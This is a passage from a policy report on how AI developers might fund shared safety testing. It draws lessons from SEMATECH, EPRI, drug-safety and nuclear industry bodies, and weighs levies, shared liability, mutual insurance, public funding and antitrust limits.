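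*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes Sematech's annual dues as 1% of a member's chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million of sales would therefore have paid 2%, and one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. A more recent chip research body set lower fees. Natcast's *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) lists a full annual fee of $50,000 for a company with $50 million of chip revenue and $3 million for the largest companies.

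SEMATECH's members paid $100 million a year, and the Defense Department roughly matched that. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 4603* capped public money at half the cost of the research. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the government's total contribution at about $850 million.

At first SEMATECH kept its results from companies that hadn't paid. Equipment makers that developed a machine with its help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's knowledge for two years. Outsiders and equipment makers objected strongly to the sales ban. SEMATECH dropped it in late 1991, although members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

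LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed in 1993. They complained that it had turned from developing manufacturing processes to giving cash to equipment companies. Its spending on projects with those companies had risen from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. SEMATECH required two years' notice, which gave it time to adjust its budget. A joint fund for AI testing could also lose members if it moved from evaluation suites to general research grants.

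### Less duplication or less effort?

Irwin and Klenow compared six SEMATECH members with 65 other companies, using accounts from 1970 to 1993. They estimated that membership lowered a company's total research spending, including its dues, by about 1.4% of sales. That came to roughly $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

They considered two reasons why companies might join. Members might be committing themselves to research that none would fund alone because rivals would benefit too, in which case total spending should rise. Or they might be sharing work that each would otherwise have repeated, in which case it should fall. Irwin and Klenow took the fall as evidence of sharing. In their model, a member's effective research is

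own spending + 2θS

where S is what all the members together pay SEMATECH, the 2 reflects the federal match, and θ is how much of a member's own research one dollar of SEMATECH's research replaces. With 14 equal members each paying 1% of sales, S is 14% of one member's sales. A member can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales, which saves it (28θ − 1)% after dues.

A saving of 1.4% implies that θ is about 0.086. At that value, members would have saved only 0.2% of sales without the federal match, so most of their gain would have come from public money.

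This calculation assumes that members did as much useful research as before, but spending could also have fallen because they did less. If six AI developers replace six copies of the same $1 million virology suite with one shared copy, their spending falls by $5 million and no test is lost. Suppose instead that each developer spends $1 million on a different test, and all six drop their tests because they expect the pool to cover them. If the pool pays for only one, spending again falls by $5 million, but five tests are lost.

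To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure what the spending produced. Irwin and Klenow tried this with profits, which should have risen by about as much as members saved on research. They estimated that profits rose by 5 to 7% of sales, far more than the savings could explain. Members may have prospered for other reasons, since the dollar had fallen, the US had made a chip trade agreement with Japan, and demand had moved towards microprocessors. The productivity data were too erratic to help.

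The estimated fall in spending is uncertain. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. The original paper reported one estimate as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, but they got 0.01. They did reproduce another estimate, which gave more weight to large companies, at 1.53 points. They then added companies and five more years of data, but the margins of error stayed large. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

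They also showed how sharing can increase spending. Suppose two developers each need $3 million of preliminary work and $2 million of work on their own model to get a result worth $4 million. Neither would go ahead alone, since the cost is $5 million. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $3.5 million and both go ahead, so total spending rises from nothing to $7 million. A shared question set could have this effect if it made each developer's own elicitation worthwhile.

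The members' later decisions are better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. *SEMATECH 1987–1997* records that SEMATECH's board voted in July 1994 to continue without federal money. After the subsidy ended in 1996, members paid more than before, and by the early 2000s it had 13 corporate members, five of them foreign. Matching public funds may therefore be most useful at the start, before companies know what the shared work is worth.

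### EPRI: what competition did to voluntary dues

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) began in 1972, after Congress considered creating a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity bills. To avoid the tax, power companies offered to set up and pay for their own institute. According to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, EPRI's original dues depended on a utility's customers, generating capacity and revenue. Members received all the results. At EPRI's peak, its members owned about 90% of US generating capacity.

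Paying dues was easy for the utilities because regulators let them recover research costs from customers, so the dues cost shareholders little. Each utility also had a local monopoly, so the other members were not rivals. Both conditions began to change in the 1990s, when governments opened electricity markets to competition. In terms of the earlier six-developer model, a utility had to pay the full cost of its contribution just as its neighbours' gains began to hurt it.

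Rezendes (1998) told Congress in *Electric Utility Restructuring* that, adjusted for inflation, contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, or by nearly 30%. Of the 80 companies that congressional auditors contacted, 12 left EPRI in those years, and most of the others stayed but paid less. If the companies that left were of average size, their departure explains only about half the fall, so counting members would have missed much of the decline in funding.

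Utilities also shifted their spending from joint, long-term research to proprietary projects with quick returns. If competition between AI developers became fiercer, they might similarly stay in a joint body but move the useful work in-house.

EPRI responded by letting members choose which projects to fund. Each project went ahead only if enough companies bought a share, and those that didn't pay received none of the results. EPRI promised results at a fixed price, which reduced the risk to buyers. It now divides the work finely. *EPRI's Portfolio Pricing*, a price list for one utility, lists a programme on advanced generation and carbon capture at $43,306.

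The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) let members choose which research to fund. This gave them more control but discouraged them from funding long or risky projects, so EPRI set aside about 12% of its budget for strategic research. A shared AI testing body could similarly let developers buy the tests they need and put a fixed share of every payment toward tests for dangers that no current model poses.

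EPRI survived, and its *Consolidated Financial Statements* show revenue of $510 million in 2025. Less than half came from membership, and about $67 million came from government contracts and grants. Prices have roughly doubled since the mid-1990s, so even this total is worth less than members' contributions alone in 1996. EPRI's membership has since spread to more than 38 other countries. Its largest programme, at 36% of spending, is nuclear power, an industry in which every company has reason to fear an accident at another's plant.

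### Drug companies that check one another's tests

Before trying a new drug on people, companies look for signs that it damages organs such as the kidneys. Many had developed their own tests for this, but according to Drug Discovery Online (2006), the tests were of limited value to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because no independent party had validated them. A company that kept a better test secret could not easily use the results to persuade the FDA.

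The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium began in 2006 to solve this problem. Its members agreed to test each other's methods, and the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit, assembled the evidence for regulators. Sauer, Walker and Porter (2015) report in *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* that the consortium had 18 corporate members. Its money came from an FDA grant and a membership fee, and companies also contributed research in kind. The size of the fee and any formula for setting it do not appear to be public.

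Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006) reports that a member could patent a test developed through the consortium but had to let the other members use it. Once the FDA accepts a test for a stated purpose, any drug developer can rely on that decision without submitting the evidence again. Outsiders can therefore use the most valuable result without contributing, but members still gain because the FDA now accepts their own tests.

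Regulators in the US, Europe and Japan accepted seven urine tests that detect kidney damage in rats. In 2018 the FDA accepted a combined measure of six substances in urine for early trials in healthy people. BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018) describes this as the first decision of its kind. The measure is for comparing groups of volunteers who take different doses, not for diagnosing one person. The FDA has since accepted a blood test for liver damage that is especially useful in people with muscle disease, because muscle injury can also raise the results of the usual liver tests.

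C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* says members shared data from more than 90 laboratory and animal studies and more than ten clinical studies to support its submissions. These figures show that rivals cooperated and regulators used the results, but not how many injuries the tests prevented.

The members did not have to reveal everything about their new drugs to do this work. They checked possible tests for pancreas damage using poisons with known effects and some of their own drug candidates. AI developers could similarly check a new evaluation suite on old models, or on models deliberately trained to have a known fault, before each developer runs it on its own unreleased models.

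### Research that both carmakers and their regulator could trust

Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both needed to know how exhaust fumes affect health, but each might distrust research that the other had paid for. The government had also accused carmakers in 1969 of using joint work to delay smog controls, so an institute run by the industry would have had little credibility.

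In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle and engine makers set up the Health Effects Institute, with each side providing half of its core budget. The manufacturers divide their half according to their US sales, so a company with 10% of sales would pay about 5% of the core budget. In the 2010s each side paid around $5 million a year. Anyone can read the published findings for free.

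The institute is set up to keep its funders from influencing its findings. Neither the EPA nor the manufacturers sit on its board, whose first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results and publishes a commentary alongside them. The institute publishes both positive and negative results and does not recommend policies.

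The Health Effects Institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. A Harvard study of six US cities had found that people in the most polluted city were 26% more likely to die during the study than people in the cleanest, after allowing for differences such as smoking. The EPA used this research to justify stricter limits on fine particles, and industry groups demanded the underlying data. Harvard would not publish confidential records about the participants, but it let a team chosen by the institute examine them. In 2000 the team reported a figure of 28%, almost the same as the original.

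This result was unwelcome to companies that opposed the limits, including some in industries that helped fund the institute. It made the Harvard study much harder to dismiss as a mistake, though the political argument over air pollution continued. The Frontier Model Forum has no comparable separation between its funders and its research.

### INPO: inspection by people who share the risk

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The operators of other US nuclear plants realised that one company's mistake could turn the public against all of them, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

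INPO mainly inspects nuclear plants. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends about two weeks at each plant, watching how people work and looking for weaknesses. INPO also circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. Members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they have, and the federal government does not match them. INPO's budget was around $100 million in 2010, or about $1 million per reactor.

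Every company that operates a US commercial reactor belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A company that left would have trouble insuring its plants, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also makes operators share the cost of a disaster. If the damage exceeds the insurance on one plant, the operators of all the others can owe more than $150 million per reactor.

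The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its ratings from the public but tells the heads of member companies how their plants compare. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how this embarrassed executives in front of people whose opinions they valued. But INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for new management, and the chief executive left the following year. Rees concludes that INPO relied on the threat that the regulator could close a plant.

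US reactors became much more reliable in this period. The typical number of unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. Plants' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the regulator tightened its own rules at the same time and every operator joined INPO, which left no similar plants outside the scheme for comparison.

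INPO also kept its members when electricity markets opened to competition, while EPRI's dues fell. A utility could cut its research budget without immediate harm, but it could not easily leave INPO. This suggests that competition weakens a joint body mainly when members can leave or pay less with little harm.

### Responsible Care: membership without much enforcement

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster, a gas leak in December 1984 from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main US chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join. Members promised to follow shared codes covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and transport. The association paid for the programme from members' dues, which rose with each company's chemical sales, and received no matching public money.

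In the first decade of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, companies mostly reported their own progress, and the trade association expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants to test whether the program worked. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

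The comparison is imperfect, because companies chose whether to join and members may have differed from outsiders in ways that the data didn't capture. But a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), which tried to correct for this, also found that members' plants released more pollution than similar plants outside the programme, by about 16% when weighted by toxicity. King and Lenox suspected that dirty companies used membership as cover. A joint AI safety body could likewise attract careless developers if membership improved their reputation without requiring them to do anything difficult.

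Responsible Care did better on accidents. In a companion study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it reduced them by about two thirds. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its staff, so companies have reason to follow shared advice on preventing one even without a penalty, but much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. By this reasoning, AI developers are more likely to use shared advice about protecting their own models from theft than a costly shared safeguard against harm to outsiders.

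The association began to require independent certification in the mid-2000s and to publish figures on members' safety and emissions. Auditors now check whether a company has a working system for managing its risks. This improves on self-reporting, but a company can have a well-documented system and still pollute more than its rivals. Companies also choose their own certifiers from an approved list, which leaves some of the conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform removed.

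### Which conditions recur?

The table compares the conditions under which the six bodies worked.

| Body | Public money | Does a regulator use the product? | Do members share the cost of one member's failure? | What happens to outsiders or members that fall short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Up to half until 1996 | No | No | Outsiders got equipment later |
| EPRI | Some contracts and grants | Sometimes | Mainly in nuclear power | Non-payers receive no project results |
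| Predictive Safety Testing Consortium | FDA grant | Yes | Little | Outsiders can use accepted tests |
| Health Effects Institute | Half of core funds | Yes | Little | Outsiders can read the findings |
| INPO | None | Indirectly | Yes, by law and through insurance | A company outside INPO could lose its insurance |
| Responsible Care | None | No | Yes, through reputation | Expelled nobody in its first decade |

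The most useful comparison is between INPO, the US nuclear power industry's safety body, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program. Both were created after a disaster, in industries where one company's accident could damage every company's reputation. That risk persuaded companies to join, but Responsible Care's early members could ignore its codes and remain members. INPO had inspectors, an insurer that took their findings into account and a regulator that could shut a plant. Concern for reputation therefore seems enough to create a joint body, but not enough to make its weakest members improve.

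Drug companies compete at least as hard as the electricity companies that cut their payments to EPRI, yet they continued to share safety tests. They probably did so mainly because the FDA would accept a jointly checked test more readily than a private one. If a government body accepted a shared AI evaluation suite as evidence that a developer had met its legal duties, the suite would give developers a benefit they could not get by building their own. It could also survive some free riding, as the drug tests did.

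The three bodies with the strongest research records all received public money, but for different purposes. It encouraged chipmakers to start work whose value they could not yet judge, and SEMATECH eventually managed without it. At the Health Effects Institute, public money also balanced the influence of industry, and the institute's findings would lose credibility without the public half of its funding.

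The power to expel a company works only if the company can't easily replace the benefits of membership. INPO had that power because a reactor needs insurance. EPRI could withhold a report, but a utility might decide to do without it. SEMATECH found that shutting out non-members also hurt the equipment makers its members relied on.

Six cases can't establish how much each condition contributes, especially since several of the conditions often occur together. The cases are also famous bodies that lasted for many years, and there are fewer studies of joint schemes that collapsed early. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that any industry association would work, but not to show how to design a successful one.

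### Where AI is different

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, compared with SEMATECH's 14 and the drug consortium's 18. If members pay equal shares, one departure raises the others' bills by 20% in a body of six, compared with about 8% in a body of 14. Expelling a major developer would also leave a large part of the industry outside the scheme. But six companies can negotiate more easily than 18, and each receives a larger share of any benefit to the industry.

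AI tests also go out of date much faster. A kidney responds to a poison in much the same way from one decade to the next, so drug companies could wait 12 years from the consortium's launch for the FDA to accept its first test for human trials. Later, the FDA took more than two years, from September 2022 to December 2024, to accept C-Path's plan for a new panel of kidney tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. If an AI regulator took that long to approve a fixed set of questions, the test would be out of date by the time it was approved. The regulator could instead approve the method for writing, checking and replacing questions, so that each new set would not need a separate decision.

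A shared test can also reveal which developer is ahead. A kidney test shows whether a drug is harmful but reveals little about how well it treats a disease. In AI, the same score can measure both danger and commercial value. Suppose the best public model completes 30% of the tasks in a hacking test and a developer's unreleased model completes 60%. The result is a safety warning, but rivals who see it also learn that the developer has made a large advance in programming and cybersecurity. They might respond by speeding up their own work.

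This gives developers a reason to keep their scores from each other, even if they are happy to share the cost of the test. INPO's practice of showing executives how their plants compare would be harder to copy. The Health Effects Institute is a more promising example because its team examined Harvard's confidential records and published a conclusion without releasing them. An AI testing body could likewise publish its methods and say whether a model's safeguards were adequate for its abilities, while keeping the exact scores confidential until release. Until then, outsiders would have to trust the body's judgement, so developers could not be allowed to control it.

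## Could compulsory fees replace voluntary contributions?

A levy ends free riding among the companies it covers by requiring them all to pay. In the earlier example, six developers do best with a $20 million fund, but A voluntarily pays $6 million and the rest pay nothing. If a law charged each developer its own b, the fund would reach $20 million.

A small levy would not increase testing, though. Suppose it raised $6 million, again in proportion to b. A would pay $1.8 million and stop giving voluntarily, the other five would pay $4.2 million, and the fund would buy the same tests as before. Only money raised beyond $6 million would pay for extra testing.

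Compulsion also creates problems that a voluntary fund doesn't have. Someone must decide which developers to cover. If B escaped the levy and the fund kept its $20 million budget, the other five would each pay 25% more. Someone must also set the rate, and a body that can compel payment can collect too much. At $30 million, another dollar of testing is worth only 67 cents to the six developers, but they can't leave. $30 million may still be the right total if the public benefits too, so neither the companies nor the body that spends the money is a good judge of the amount. A levy also brings in the same income even if the fund buys poor tests, because developers can't stop paying as they could with a voluntary fund.

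### From a federal watchdog to a private authority

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body to test the most capable models. It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers, and operate under federal oversight. To attract skilled staff and pay for computing, its funding would be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry". Hassabis's own company would have to pay, but he named no rate or formula.

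The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as frontier-class. At first developers would hand over such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew.

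In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said independent members should hold most seats on the watchdog's board and hoped it would be running before the end of the year. He also expected companies to see the frontier label as prestigious. That might persuade some to join, but if the fee were large, a developer could still keep a model's public scores just below the threshold to avoid paying.

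Other developers wanted the federal government to do more of the work itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured an agency like the FAA, with power to block unsafe models. OpenAI's June blueprint would strengthen CAISI, the government's own testing centre, and replace state AI laws with a federal version (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the government's role.

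The administration considered the idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described plans for an independent regulator that would take advice from industry. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft executive order called for a self-regulatory body, according to two people who had seen it. The order never took effect. According to 李's account of a later story by The Information, it stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it.

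On 15 September, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI has not confirmed the body's name, its timetable or the decision to go ahead without government oversight, which unnamed people described to The Information later that month.

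李 reports those people as saying that the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify independent auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided how companies would become members or whether the authority would run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some of the group doubted that it had enough resources and wanted more tests in addition to those it runs.

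As of early December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have announced a launch, a membership list or a fee. The White House accord has moved faster. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord keeps US oversight self-regulatory. According to Stan, its signatories have since set January dates for standards on internal controls. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders reportedly opposed the federal body. The accord makes the authority's task harder because developers could end up with two sets of standards.

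The authority couldn't charge a levy without legal backing. Federal law requires US brokers that deal with the public to join a body such as FINRA, so a broker that refuses to pay can be forced out of business. Without a similar law, an AI developer could refuse to pay the authority and keep operating. The authority's fee would then be a voluntary subscription, with the same weaknesses as the Frontier Model Forum's dues, unless governments, insurers or large customers began to insist on membership.

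### How FINRA and the audit regulator bill companies

FINRA charges brokers fees based on their income, staff and trading. The table shows a year's fees for a hypothetical broker at the 2021 rates.

| Charge | 2021 rate | The broker's figures | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $1,200 on the first $1M, then 0.0365% to 0.2599%, depending on the band | $200M of revenue | $157,735 |
| Staff | $150 each for the first 5 registered people, $140 for the next 20, $130 for the rest | 500 people | $65,300 |
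| Trading | $0.000119 for each share sold | 1 billion shares | $119,000 |
| Total | | | $342,035 |

FINRA has raised its fees in stages since then. By 2026, the trading charge was $0.000195 a share, so selling the same billion shares would cost $195,000. Using three bases makes the bill harder to avoid, because a broker with low income but heavy trading still pays for the supervision of its trades. FINRA has to file fee changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it, so it can't raise its own income without the SEC knowing.

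The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US-listed companies, charges compulsory fees. It sets a budget, the SEC approves it, and listed companies pay most of it in proportion to their market value. Companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing. For 2025, listed companies owed roughly $350 million. If those companies were worth $60 trillion in total, a company worth $600 billion would owe $3.5 million, or about $5.80 for each $1 million of value.

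The board inspects accounting firms, but other companies pay most of this fee, so an accounting firm can't threaten to withhold much of the board's income after a harsh inspection. The board can also collect the fee easily, because auditors may not sign off a company's accounts while its fee is overdue. Illinois could copy this rule by barring auditors from signing off a frontier developer's accounts until the developer has paid a testing levy.

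### What those formulas would charge AI developers

Under FINRA's 2021 income bands, OpenAI would owe about $5.1 million on its 2025 revenue of $13 billion. Microsoft would owe about $198 million on the $245 billion of revenue mentioned earlier, most of it from products that have nothing to do with training frontier models. Its revenue was about 19 times OpenAI's, but its bill would be about 39 times as large because FINRA's rate jumps above $25 billion.

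FINRA avoids this problem because its members are brokerage companies, often subsidiaries of larger banks, that file their own accounts, so it doesn't charge a bank for its mortgages. A government could require each technology group to put its frontier AI work in a separate company, but the group could then reduce that company's revenue, and therefore its levy, by having it charge its sister businesses a low price for the models.

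Staff numbers would be a poor basis for charging AI developers fees. Brokers' employees have to register and pass exams, so FINRA knows how many there are, but nobody licenses AI researchers. At FINRA's 2021 rates, 5,000 researchers would bring in only about $650,000. A developer would also pay less if it handed more of its research to AI as its models became more capable.

The nearest equivalent to trading is model usage. A charge of one cent per million tokens would raise $10 million on a quadrillion tokens. Such a charge comes closer to charging for exposure to risk, since a widely used model gives more people the chance to misuse it. But a developer can't count the tokens others generate with downloaded weights, and it might have little reason to count those its staff generate with an unreleased model.

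Market value has a different flaw. Suppose a fund needs $60 million from three developers. X is a listed technology group worth $4 trillion, with a tenth of its value in AI. Y is a listed AI company worth $1 trillion. Z is a private AI company that investors valued at $600 billion when it last raised money.

| Developer | Pays by total value, listed companies only | Pays by AI value, private companies included |
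|---|---|---|
| X | $48M | $12M |
| Y | $12M | $30M |
| Z | Nothing | $18M |

The second column is fairer, but someone has to estimate how much of X's value comes from AI and rely on a price for Z that may be a year old. X would argue for a low estimate and Y for a high one. The first column needs only public share prices, but it charges X for its other businesses and exempts Z.

No single base for the levy works well. A mixture like FINRA's would be harder to avoid. Half the levy could perhaps be based on AI revenue and half on training compute. A developer that gave its models away would still pay on its training compute, and one that sold access to a rival's models would pay on its revenue.

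### Making rivals pay for a catastrophe

Governments could also make developers pay for one another's disasters and let the companies decide how to prevent them. Under shared residual liability, the company that causes a catastrophe pays first, and its peers divide whatever damages it can't afford. US nuclear operators are already subject to a limited version of this rule.

Suppose an accident at one of six developers would cause $60 billion of damage, and that company could pay only $20 billion. Under the rule, the other five would split the remaining $40 billion, owing $8 billion each. If the chance of such an accident is one in a thousand each year, the rule costs each of the five an average of $8 million a year. A $5 million test that halved the risk would save each of them $4 million, or $20 million in total. They would have a strong reason to buy the test and to question a careless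 rival closely.

Although shared liability makes joint testing more valuable to each developer, it doesn't make anyone pay for the test. The test saves each rival only $4 million, so none would buy it alone, and each would prefer that the other four pay. A cost-sharing rule is still needed to raise the money. Shared liability also gives companies a reason to limit the assets they could lose. A group that released its riskiest model through a subsidiary with $1 billion of assets would leave $59 billion of the same damage to its rivals, unless the law made the parent company liable too. And liability is least reliable in the worst disasters, where the damage could exceed everything the industry owns or leave nobody to sue.

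### An insurer that the developers own

Compulsory insurance would collect money before an accident. If developers had to insure through a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), the mutual could spend part of their premiums on joint safety research.

The case for a single insurer is that it gains from research that helps any of its members. Suppose each of six developers has a one in a thousand chance a year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year for each, or $60 million in total. Research that costs $4 million a year and cuts each developer's risk by a tenth would save $6 million a year. Six separate insurers would save only $1 million each, so none would pay for the research alone. A mutual that covered all six would save the full $6 million.

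But insurers limit what they will pay, and the mutual would consider only the losses it covered. If its policies were capped at $1 billion, the same research would save it just $600,000, and it would turn the project down. AI insurers also have no long record of claims to help them set premiums, and six companies are a small group to spread a loss across. If all six used the same flawed safeguard, they could have accidents at the same time.

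Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government cover the disasters that private insurers can't. Developers would have to pay the government fees based on their risk, which it would estimate partly by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. The fees would help fund safety research through quadratic funding, a way of matching private gifts. To find a project's total budget, the fund takes the square root of each company's gift, adds the roots and squares the result. The fees cover the difference between that total and the companies' gifts.

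In the six-developer example, this formula produces exactly the right total, $20 million. A gives $1.8 million, B $0.8 million, C and D $0.45 million each, and E and F $0.2 million each. These gifts come to $3.9 million, and the pool adds the other $16.1 million. Each developer gives more readily because its gift attracts extra money. Each still chooses which projects to support, so the levy's managers don't have to guess which tests developers need.

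The formula is easy to cheat. If a developer gives $1 million to a project nobody else supports, the project gets $1 million. If the developer sends the same money through four subsidiaries in equal parts, the project gets $4 million. Rivals could also agree to support each other's favourite projects. Because there are only six companies, all well known, the fund could count each company and its subsidiaries as one giver, but secret deals between rivals would be harder to stop. The result also depends on developers' fees not rising when they give more.

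### Testing paid for by taxpayers

Funding institutes through taxes avoids the argument over company fees. The UK government gives its AI Security Institute about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year. That is more than seven times the AI Safety Fund and would pay for 46 biology trials like Active Site's. American funding has been much smaller. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI the following year.

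There is a good case for paying for evaluations with taxes. The public gains from safer models, so it can reasonably pay for some of the tests. A developer also can't cut the testers' budget after a bad result, and government testers can use classified information about weapons that no private fund could obtain. But taxpayers would then pay a business cost for some of the richest companies in the world, and a new government could change the priorities of the government's testing institute or close it.

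Countries can also free ride on each other. Britain produces about 3% of the world's economic output. If the benefits of its testing were spread in proportion to output, Britain would receive about 3 pence of every £1 of benefit it created. The testing may still be worth paying for, as it was for developer A, but other governments have the same reason to wait as the other developers did.

Governments could charge companies for testing. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA when they apply for approval, and those fees help the agency employ enough reviewers. AI developers might accept similar fees in return for quick, predictable decisions. Axios reports that in 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. A delay like that could easily cost a large developer more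 than its share of a testing levy.

An international body could deal with free riding between countries. In 2023 Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed one in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. It would bring developers and outside evaluators together to coordinate tests and responses to dangerous results. They hoped it would widen the range of evaluators, divide the work better and correct the bad incentives of testers who depend on developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already does some of this work, but its members don't include developers or private evaluators.

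The consortium would face the funding problem on a larger scale. Its founders would first have to persuade developers, evaluators and governments to pay, and no world authority could tax those that refused. A few governments could start by each charging the developers that sell in their markets, then pool part of the income.

### Who controls it and who escapes it

The Straits Times quotes Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accusing the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. As a competitor, Gomez has an interest in the outcome, but the danger is real. The companies that write the first benchmarks could choose tests that their own models handle well, or set standards that a company with a thousand safety staff can easily afford but that would ruin one with ten.

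Hassabis's answer was a board with an independent majority and open-source representatives, answerable to the US government. That answer is fair for the federal body but weaker for the private authority, which has reportedly dropped government oversight. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, allows self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role. FINRA's history supports some caution even where a regulator is watching. In 2009 a committee of its board found that its examiners had missed chances to catch Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* puts more weight on design, and the existing bodies suggest it would be sensible to have a government agency approve the fee rate and people who don't work for the payers choose the tests.

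The fee itself need not be a heavy burden for small developers. At FINRA's 2021 income rates, a company with $50 million of revenue would pay about $95,000, less than a fifth of the Frontier Model Forum's probable dues. Hassabis would also exempt models below the frontier. Complying is the greater burden, since a small company may have nobody to prepare a model for testing and may not survive many months of delay. It also needs to know the rules in advance. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers were already complaining in August about a lack of openness. A body funded by the levy could pay for help with testing at small companies and publish its methods while keeping the questions secret.

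Open-weight developers are a harder case because they may earn almost nothing from a model that millions of people use. A fee based on revenue would then collect little from them, while a fee based on compute could make them stop publishing their models. If they stopped, the public would lose a useful product but also avoid the risk from a model that cannot be recalled once it is released. A small fee on compute, with grants to cover it for universities and nonprofits, seems a reasonable compromise.

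Foreign developers are the most likely to escape compulsory fees. Hassabis would require any frontier-class model, from any country, to undergo the tests before entering the US market. That gives the body power over a foreign company that wants American customers, but not over one that posts its weights online and sells nothing in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber capabilities and more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. US developers would then pay for testing while some of the riskiest models came from companies that didn't pay the fees.

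If foreign developers didn't pay the levy, the budget would have a gap, but their open models could still be tested. Anyone can download open weights and test them without the developer's permission, and the UK institute's hacking test cost very little to run on a DeepSeek model. Once US developers had paid to create a test suite, they could add a foreign open model at little cost and learn what attackers could already use. The levy's managers could warn the public and help companies prepare their defences, but they couldn't make the foreign developer fix the model or take back the copies already downloaded.

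## Does competition law let rivals pool safety testing?

US competition law mostly lets rival developers build a safety test together and share the cost. It is much stricter when they agree on what to charge, what to sell or when to release it. The public debate in late 2026 has been about agreements to slow AI development, which carry far more legal risk than shared testing.

### How US courts judge agreements between rivals

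Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal per se, so the companies' reasons are no defence. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most joint safety work would probably pass this test, including red-teaming one another's models and sharing incident reports.

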